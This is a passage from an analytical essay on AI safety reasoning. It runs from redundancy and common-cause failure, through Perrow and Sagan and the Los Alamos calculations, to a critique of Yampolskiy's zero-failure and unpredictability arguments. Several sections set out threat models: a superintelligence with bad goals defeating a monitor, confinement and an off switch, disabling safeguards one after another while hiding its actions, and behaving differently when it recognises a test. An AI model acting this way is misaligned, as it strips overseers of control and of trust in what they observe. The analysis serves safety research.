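The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. The students had different backgrounds, and all the shared faults Knight and Leveson had identified by then involved programs from both universities. The most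 experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the shared mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

When several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. It also happens in hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In their experiment, the common cause was the problem itself, which had hard parts where different people went wrong in the same way.

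Knight and Leveson had studied one problem and short programs, the longest about a thousand lines, and they said their result did not mean that N-version programming never works. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini judge in *Modelling software design diversity* that there is also clear evidence that using diverse programs gives some gain in reliability over using one. The method had always been expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

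Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish how much backups help in very reliable systems. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If you ran the system for a hundred years, you would have a better than 90% chance of never seeing a double failure. You might then conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, when the true rate was more than three hundred times higher. Experiments can reveal dependence between safeguards, as Knight and Leveson's did, but finding none doesn't show that the safeguards are independent enough.

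The combined argument about superintelligence has a similar weak point, although here it favours the pessimists. If a laboratory uses a sealed computer, a monitoring program and an off switch, each of which fails one time in a hundred, the chance of all three failing together is one in a million only if the failures have separate causes. If the same few people designed all three and overlooked a strategy the AI could use, that strategy might defeat all three.

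### Whether organisations can run dangerous systems safely

Social scientists have disagreed about how much operators can do to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping through it. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply that would have kept the core covered.

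Perrow thought two features made such accidents unavoidable. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If an odd combination of rules leaves a student without a supervisor, there is time to find one. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can usually tell what is going wrong. A nuclear plant has both features. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because he thought they came from the nature of the system, and he allowed that they could be rare.

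Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling required contradictory kinds of management. Complex systems need operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled ones need people who follow a drill immediately. He argued that no organisation could do both and that adding safety devices would make the system even more complex. He concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Tight coupling is close to what Wiener feared in fast machines.

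Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to be doing what Perrow called impossible. Crews on American aircraft carriers, for example, land jets at short intervals among fuel, bombs and other aircraft, with very few serious accidents. The researchers found that leaders put safety first, that people constantly trained and checked each other's work, and that a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing. Crews followed the hierarchy in routine work, but deferred to whoever had the relevant skill when the pace picked up. This became known as high-reliability theory, and it is a direct answer to Perrow's claim about management. But a carrier crew gets to practise on thousands of landings, and navies lost many aircraft and pilots while learning how to land them safely.

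The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that looked favourable to the Berkeley group, because the United States had kept thousands of warheads on alert for decades without an accidental nuclear war. He found a long series of close calls in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

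Another case shows how a backup can add to the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 a bomber on this duty, with four hydrogen bombs aboard, caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. If it had fallen on the base, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as commanders would have expected in a Soviet attack.

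Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. He was also sceptical about learning from accidents, because organisations that feared blame tended to hide their close calls or describe them as proof that the safeguards worked. A defender of the Berkeley group could reply that the safeguards often did work, as when the officer at Volk Field reached the runway in time. The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't settle which theory is right. By 1993, two nuclear powers had faced each other for 44 years. If those years count as a test without a failure, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of about 7% on the yearly chance of such a war, so the record is compatible with excellent management but also with a good deal of luck.

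### Two calculations at Los Alamos

Some decisions have to be right the first time. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. He took the problem to Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division and, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, knew as much about fusion as anyone. Bethe and others became convinced that it couldn't happen. They couldn't settle the question by experiment, because the only full test was to explode a bomb.

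Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test. They reasoned that a reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained more energy from fusion than it lost. The most worrying fuel was nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that they react whenever they collide, which greatly exaggerates the danger. Heated air loses energy because its hot electrons give off radiation, and air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes.

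They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but at the worst temperature the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was only about 1.6. They calculated that to reach that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which would take the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of completely fissioned material. In a ball that large, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off even more of their energy.

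The report ends less confidently than it begins. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that in its last paragraphs the three physicists admit a "distant possibility" that some more complex kind of burning could sustain itself. They add that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Teller had written in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts then. Another physicist, Percy Bridgman, worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

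The calculation was right. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory found that the sea would need twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as it has before a bomb could ignite it, and even then the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons.

The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its power because they misjudged its fusion fuel. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the designers expected it to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which released more tritium and made the blast two and a half times as powerful as the designers had expected. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat,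 and one of the boat's crew died. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) calls the test the greatest radiological disaster in American history.

Nielsen compares the two calculations and says he is glad the physicists were right about the nitrogen and wrong about the lithium. It is hard to see how an outsider in 1950 could have known which kind of calculation to trust, since excellent scientists did both. One difference is that the LA-602 physicists were trying to prove that something couldn't happen, so they could exaggerate every danger they knew of, while the Castle Bravo designers wanted to predict the yield. But exaggeration protects only against errors in the reactions that were considered, and the lithium-7 reaction was effectively left out. The "less simple" burning that worried Teller and his colleagues would have been the same sort of omission.

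### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford turned this worry into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, they say, the report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

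P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose you think there is only one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that even if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first product is about one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

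A better calculation within the same argument that lowered the figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would still leave a total risk of about one in a million. Doubts about the argument matter when someone claims that a risk is tiny, but they would barely change a calculated risk of 10%.

The chance that a paper's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model too narrow, as with Castle Bravo. Or someone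 may make a mistake in the calculation. Even hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong.

Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a kind of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied mainly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars we see. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it calculated.

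After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if such disasters were common, anyone left to think about them would be on a planet that had been lucky. They corrected the argument and got an even lower risk, so this flaw had not hidden any danger.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that someone who helped write a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, such a number is almost no guide to the actual risk, because nobody can be that sure of an argument. They were more impressed by the structure of the analysis. It argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that even if they didn't they would be unable to shed their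 electric charge as a dangerous one would have to, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If one argument failed, the next would still rule out some of the dangers it had covered.

This applies redundancy to arguments, and common causes limit it in the same way. In the earlier example, if a second argument were independent and equally good, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about 2 in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also affected the second, the total risk would be about one in 10 million, or fifty times higher. Physicists trained in the same theories may well make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

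Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that uncertainty about an argument could in principle make a risk lower as well as higher. They reply that a calculated risk close to zero can rise much more than it can fall. Another is that the method seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel. A third is that their own paper may be wrong. They calculate that even if you think there is a 90% chance that it is, you should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold.

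The least certain number here is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is for the collider. It might be extremely small, since black holes could be harmless even if the proof that they are is flawed.

Most of the disagreement about superintelligence is over how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument for a system's safety were wrong. Someone who accepts the single-failure claim thinks it would be quite likely. If they put the chance at one half, an argument with one chance in a thousand of being flawed leaves a risk of one in 2,000. To reduce the risk to one in a million, they would have to be 99.9998% sure that the argument was sound, and nothing in the history of engineering suggests that people can be that sure of an argument about a new kind of machine. Someone who expects to notice the flaw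 and correct it in time would put the chance of catastrophe much lower, and could reasonably accept the same argument.

Critics sometimes dismiss such reasoning as "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imagined disaster justifies any precaution, however improbable the disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned against launching. The engineers had no large set of trials from which to calculate a probability, so they had to rely on judgement, as people usually do when a decision can't wait. The paper replies to the objection that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

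## The comparison with a person and the standard of zero failures, 2016

Engineers use margins, backups and formal proofs to try to make failures rare. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that even rare failures would be too many in a superintelligence. He and Spellchecker argued this in 2016, using a history of AI failures, a contrast with computer security and a comparison with people.

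### Sixteen failures of AI

Their timeline of AI failures has 16 entries. The earliest is the General Problem Solver of 1959, which could not solve real-world problems. In 1982 a program designed to make discoveries learned how to cheat, and in 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. In 2011 a voice assistant, told to "call me an ambulance", began calling its user "Ambulance". The entries for 2016 include a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter, a fatal accident with a self-driving car, and a Go program of world-champion strength that lost a game.

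Yampolskiy and Spellchecker included a failure only if it came from the intelligence the system was supposed to have. They listed only the first case of each kind and left out hacking and other deliberate harm. Some of the failures they discuss happen while a system is learning, as when a vision program that was supposed to recognise tanks learned to tell the backgrounds of the photographs apart. Others happen once the system is in use.

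They report that the timeline has an exponential trend, and ten of the 16 entries come from 2015 and 2016. But many more AI systems were in use by then, and journalists were writing about them more. Yampolskiy also thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people asked for examples tend to remember recent ones. Without a count of how often people used these systems, the list can't show whether the systems were failing at a higher rate.

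Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw a general rule from the timeline, that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". They admit that it may seem trivial, but they use it to predict that sarcasm detectors will mistake sincere remarks for sarcasm, a robot explorer on Mars will fall into a crater, and AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not. A general AI could fail in all the ways that narrow systems do, and in new ways that combine them.

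The rule is believable for tasks like these, which a system performs many times in varied conditions. It does not predict how often a system will fail or how much the failure will matter, and it counts a lost game of Go the same as a false report of nuclear war. It also has exceptions. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that people can check the source code of a simple tic-tac-toe program and that such a program is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

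A computer security team only tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think that people get only one chance with a superintelligence and must make sure that no attack ever succeeds. They conclude that this standard is unachievable, and that the best anyone can hope for is a "probabilistically safe" system. They don't recommend a ban, which they think nobody could enforce, but they believe narrow AI could provide most of the benefits people want.

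### The Safe Human Problem

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use the name "Safe Human Problem" for the task of guaranteeing that a particular person will never do serious harm. They observe that people have tried to make each other safe for thousands of years, with laws, education, religion, punishment, love and even eugenics, but people still lie, steal and kill. Anyone who is free to choose may take a bribe or put their own interests first. They conclude that a society can at most reduce such behaviour to a level it can survive.

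Yampolskiy and Spellchecker present the link between human safety and AI safety as a reduction, a standard method in computer science. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing that a solution to B would also solve A. For example, finding the middle value in a list of numbers reduces to sorting the list, because you can read the middle value off the sorted list. They propose to reduce the problem of making a general AI safe to the problem of making a human safe, since both involve an agent of at least human intelligence that can affect the world. They leave the formal version for other work.

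This reduction runs in the wrong direction for their purpose. It would show that if people could make a human safe, they could make an AI safe, but not that failing with humans means failing with AI. Similarly, sorting a long list is one way to find its middle value, but finding that value doesn't require as much work as sorting, because there are quicker methods.

To show that AI safety is at least as hard as the Safe Human Problem, someone would need to reduce the human problem to the AI problem. One way might be to use uploads, hypothetical digital copies of human minds. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say they are as concerned about uploads as about other AIs. A method that made every possible general AI safe would have to make uploads safe too, and so would solve something close to the Safe Human Problem. But Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that developers need only one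 approach that works, not a way to make every possible AI safe. Yampolskiy answers that one safe design is no protection if somebody else builds an unsafe one on purpose.

The Safe Human Problem is still a useful analogy for thinking about values. Many researchers hope to make AI safe by teaching it human values, but humans already have those values and some of them commit murder. An AI that learned its values perfectly from people might therefore be no safer than a typical person, and a typical person has never had the power of a superintelligence.

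### How well people can predict each other

The comparison also suggests that people are unpredictable, which researchers have since measured in two very different ways. One was a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used data from a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

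The contest, called the Fragile Families Challenge, drew valid entries from 160 teams. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families while they built their models. The organisers kept back the other half and used part of it for the final test. They scored each model with the formula

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

where the average comes from the families whose outcomes the teams had seen. A model that is always right scores 1, and a model that just guesses the average for everyone scores 0.

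The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a model that scores 0.2 has a typical error only about a tenth smaller than guessing the average would, for example 0.63 points instead of 0.70 on a four-point grade scale. The complicated models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams used many different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

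A forecaster with a low score may still be right most of the time. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, and that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in frequency. Someone who predicted that no family would be evicted would be right about 94% of the time, but would score slightly below zero and have no idea which families were most at risk.

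Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the models did so badly. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divides the error into two parts. Learning error arises when a model has not found the best prediction the data allow. Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data turn out differently, and no model could remove it without more information.

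Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last survey. A girl the researchers call Bella was doing well at nine. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and did his lessons in the family dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the best model had predicted 3.15.

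Different information may give better results. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that AI models given essays could predict the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 about as well as genetic data or expert assessments could, or better. The Challenge's scores therefore measure how predictable its outcomes were from its surveys, and Salganik and colleagues caution that predictability may differ for other outcomes and groups.

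### Predicting the next choice

The other way to measure predictability is to try to predict what a person will do next. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and gradually learns which one pays better. Binz and colleagues wrote out each session in ordinary English and used the transcripts to train a version of Llama, Meta's open language model, to predict the choices. They called the resulting model Centaur.

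Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability that Centaur had given to what the person actually did, so lower scores are better. The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, which correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did well when they changed the story of an experiment from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine to a game with two.

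This is real predictive skill, but the conditions are easy, because Centaur's input includes the person's earlier choices in the same session and the person usually has only a few options. Predicting well doesn't require understanding. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could match a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. A program that small is much less intelligent than the people whose choices it predicts. So a predictor can do better than chance without being as intelligent as its subject, but Yampolskiy's 2019 proof is about being right every time, which is a much harder standard.

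The pattern in the two projects is the opposite of the one in the chess example, where the result was easy to predict and the moves were hard. Researchers could often predict a person's next choice, but they predicted a child's grades six years ahead poorly. The difference is how much control the person has over the result. A strong chess player can win against almost any reply, but Bella could not keep her father alive. If a superintelligence had more control over its circumstances than people have over theirs, its results might be easier to predict than a person's, provided somebody knew its goals.

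### How societies survive unpredictable people

Nobody can guarantee what a stranger on a train will do, but most passengers feel safe enough to fall asleep. They rely partly on most people being decent, and partly on limits that apply even to those who aren't. A violent passenger has only one body, has to sleep, and may face several people who are about as strong as he is. If he hurts someone, the police can arrest him. He also needs other people to grow his food and treat his illnesses, so he has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

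Yampolskiy and Spellchecker come close to this explanation. They write that people do harm "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with", and that powerful dictators will break every law. A dictator may be no less predictable than a shopkeeper but faces fewer limits, which suggests that the danger in the Safe Human Problem comes more from unchecked power than from unpredictability.

Even a dictator faces some limits. He can't be in two places at once, he needs generals and tax collectors who may turn against him, and he will eventually die. A superintelligence might be in many places at once by running copies of itself, which could work day and night, and it would not age. Punishment might also have little effect on it. Prison deters people who value their freedom, but switching off one copy of a program might not harm the others. People also couldn't punish a crime they never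 detected, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think people have no way to monitor a superintelligence.

A superintelligence's need for others would probably constrain it the longest. An AI system runs on computers that people build, power and repair, so a superintelligence that killed everyone before it had robots to replace them might soon stop running. Until it had those robots, it would have a selfish reason to cooperate. But people might come to need the system too. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from the terrorist Ted Kaczynski that a society might let machines make more and more of its decisions, until switching them off would amount to suicide.

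Other AI systems of similar power might play the part of the other passengers on the train. Yampolskiy thinks several superintelligences would be harder to make safe than one. He would be right if they cooperated against people, or if people were hurt in a fight between them. His claim is less clearly true if their interests conflicted and each had reason to report what the others were doing.

### Whether an AI would be easier to predict than a person

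Nobody can take Bella back to the age of nine and see how she would have done if her father had lived, but developers can run a similar experiment on an AI system. They can save a copy, run it a thousand times from the same starting point, and change one detail each time. If they also fix the random numbers it uses, the same input should produce the same output. Developers can also record everything that goes into the system and every number inside it, whereas the surveys of American families missed much of what mattered.

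Developers can also set the system's internal structure, its goals and its contact with the outside world "at will", according to Baumann in the passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Employers can't do this with their staff. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that changing an AI's source code is easier in practice than redesigning a human through DNA.

These advantages are smaller for a superintelligence. A copy run to learn what the system would do is itself a superintelligence, and may be as dangerous as the original. Ofria's simulated organisms behaved differently in the test environment, and a system that could recognise a test might too. Developers can read every number inside a system without knowing what the numbers mean. They also can't copy the world, so once the system is in use it will meet events that were in none of the thousand runs, as Charles did with the basement.

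An AI's mind may instead be unlike a human one. You can often predict a friend by imagining what you would do in her place, because your mind is similar to hers. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study where the task was to guess the moves of either a human or an artificial player in simple economic games. Although the two kinds of player had matching statistics, Centaur was right about the humans 64% of the time and about the artificial player only 35% of the time. The human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern. So skill at predicting people may not carry over to other kinds of minds. However, Centaur had trained only on human choices, and a model trained on the artificial player's moves might have done much better.

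Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has only a finite number of possible states, so there must be minds with more states than any human could ever fully understand. This is true, but it only rules out complete knowledge of such a mind. People might still be able to predict a particular outcome or property, just as they know that water in a heated kettle will boil without tracking every molecule.

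A more worrying possibility is that a superintelligence changes its values. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker give the example of people who grow up believing that their purpose is to serve God and later reason their way out of that belief. They suggest that a superintelligence might likewise come to see its concern for humans as a bias and remove it. But many intelligent people understand that evolution gave them their love for their children, and few want to lose it. When people give up a value, it is usually because it conflicts with one they hold more strongly. Whether an AI would give up its concern for humans would depend on what else it valued.

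An AI would be easier to experiment on than a person but might be harder to understand by empathy. For a weak system in a laboratory, experiments probably matter more than empathy. For a superintelligence, developers would need a way to run the experiments safely and to know that the copy in the test behaved like the one outside the test.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Yampolskiy has kept the zero-failure standard. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He repeated the comparison in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), adding that the machine must never make a mistake, however much the AI improves itself and even if criminals use or hack it. In Info-Tech's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy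 Discusses*, he puts the chance of success close to zero, but grants that one of his arguments may contain a mistake.

The analogy between a perpetual motion machine and a safeguard that never fails is weaker than it looks. Conservation of energy rules out every possible design for a perpetual motion machine, but no such law applies to safeguards. The Fundamental Theorem of Security generalises from past failures, and no record of success could refute it, because its defenders can always say to wait longer.

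But it does follow from a simple assumption. Suppose that a safeguard faces a series of independent occasions on which it might fail, and that the chance of failure is always p. Its chance of surviving n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100 occasions, 63% after 1,000, and more than 99% after 5,000. However small p is, this chance approaches 100% as the occasions continue, as long as p stays the same.

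Now suppose the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves each time because people improve the safeguard. The chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and an endless series of them adds up to only 2%. The total risk can't be more than this sum, and comes to about 1.99%. The safeguard will probably never fail, even though no single occasion is perfectly safe.

If the occasions are independent and none is certain to end in failure, eventual failure is certain only when the chances of failure add up to infinity. If those chances shrink fast enough, their sum is finite and the safeguard may last for ever. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's phrase for this requirement, which is that an AI should keep its goals through many rounds of changing itself with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability".

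Even when failure is certain eventually, it may take too long to matter. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% on the first occasion, half of 1% on the second, a third of 1% on the third, and so on. These chances shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, which makes failure certain eventually. But the total risk would not reach 50% until about 7 × 10²⁹ occasions had passed. If there had been one occasion every second since the Big Bang, there would have been fewer than 10¹⁸ so far.

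The chance of failure could also grow. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles each time because each new system is more capable than the last, the total risk after ten occasions is about 72%. Yampolskiy seems to have this case in mind when he says that the machine must work no matter how advanced AI becomes. Developers may improve their safeguards every year and still fall behind. Anyone who expects the risk to shrink must also explain why it would. If one failure ends everything, people would have to learn from weaker systems and near misses.

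The occasions may not be independent, either. Yampolskiy distinguishes controlling what a system can do, such as by confining it, from controlling what it wants. Confinement has to work every time the system tries to escape, but a system that doesn't want to escape never tries. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has good goals and never attempts harm, and a 10% chance that it has bad goals and succeeds in causing harm on 1% of occasions. The chance of failure on the first occasion is 0.1%, as in the example with a constant chance. After 1,000 occasions, the total risk is about 10% instead of 63%, and it never rises above 10%. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the system's goals are good, and more occasions don't add to it.

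This works only if the system's goals stay good. If its values could drift a little each time it learned something or rewrote its own code, each change would be another chance of failure, and the overall risk would again depend on how fast those chances shrink.

Yampolskiy could accept all of this and reply that a 2% chance of human extinction is still intolerable. He writes about existential risk that "there is no such thing as partial safety". Many people would agree with him about 2%. But people can't reduce every existential risk to zero, since an asteroid could hit the Earth in any year. If the standard is zero, a system with one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe fails just as a system with a 63% chance does, and it is hard to believe the difference doesn't matter. A low limit on the total risk would be more useful, though developers might be unable to show that they had met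 it.

### From a failed safeguard to a catastrophe

In a serious failure in 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, the one mistake it was supposed never to make. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was wrong, and no war followed. In the timeline's terms, an AI designed to do X had failed to do X, but a human was also part of the system.

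The picked locks and prison escapes used to support the Fundamental Theorem were failures of single safeguards. When Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that one failure of a superintelligence could be final, they mean a failure of the entire effort to keep it safe. One safeguard can fail without the entire effort failing. Many prisoners have escaped from their cells, but some got no further than the yard, and the police caught others within days.

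Suppose that the lock on a cell breaks. This leads to disaster only if the prisoner wants to leave and intends harm once he is out, the guards and the outer wall also fail, and he then does something terrible that nobody can repair before anyone can stop him. If each of these three conditions has a 10% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, one broken lock in a thousand leads to disaster. If each has a 90% chance, about 73% of them do.

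Today's narrow systems usually fail to meet at least one of the conditions. The voice assistant that called its user Ambulance had neither the goal of hurting anyone nor the power to do so. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's claim is strongest for a superintelligence that has bad goals and knows that people would stop it if they found out. Such a system would deliberately look for weaknesses. After getting past one safeguard, it might use what it had gained to disable the next, and it would hide what it had done for as long as it needed to. This danger would add to that of any common-cause failure the designers had left in place.

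Yampolskiy writes that losing control of a superintelligence "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people would no longer be in charge. He compares this to the life of a baby, who is much safer with its parents than without them but does not control them. Most babies do well because their parents love them, and people would depend in the same way on whatever goals the superintelligence had.

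## Attempts to prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable, 2019–2025

Comparing a superintelligence with a person suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody could predict everything it did. In 2019 Yampolskiy offered a proof of unpredictability, which he defines as people's inability to predict a system's specific actions precisely and consistently. He turns Vinge's Principle into an argument by contradiction, assuming that a superintelligence is predictable and deriving something impossible.

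1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the system would do.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He repeated the proof word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

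The third step doesn't always hold. A spy who steals the system's plans can predict its next decisions and copy them without being highly intelligent. So the proof, like Vinge's Principle, must be limited to unaided prediction in domains that people haven't mastered.

Even then, the argument shows only that the person will get at least one decision wrong, because the supposition it refutes is that they predict every decision. They might still foresee 999 decisions in 1,000. But the exception could be the decision that matters. A chess player who found 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves and blundered on the other one would probably lose the game.

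Yampolskiy allows for statistical predictions and knowledge of a system's goals, yet he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". But his proof is about predicting a system's actions, not about whether the system has a property such as safety.

The difference shows up in simple arithmetic. Nobody can multiply these two numbers at sight:

48,213,907,556,120,948,371 × 77,120,334,985,016,623,904

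But anyone can tell that the product is even without calculating it, because the second number ends in 4. With slightly more effort, you can tell that the product also ends in 4 and has 40 digits. To be equally sure that an AI system will never delete a file, you would need to find something about the system that settles the question whatever else it does. For example, it might run on a machine that has no means of deleting anything. The proof doesn't rule out such guarantees, though safety is much harder to establish than evenness.

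Yampolskiy also worries that most of the infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world have bad side effects. This is a good reason to fear a system that ignores side effects, like the machine that ran Wiener's bottle factory. But this worry concerns what the system values, and it would remain even if people could predict which path the system would take.

### Bayesian surprise

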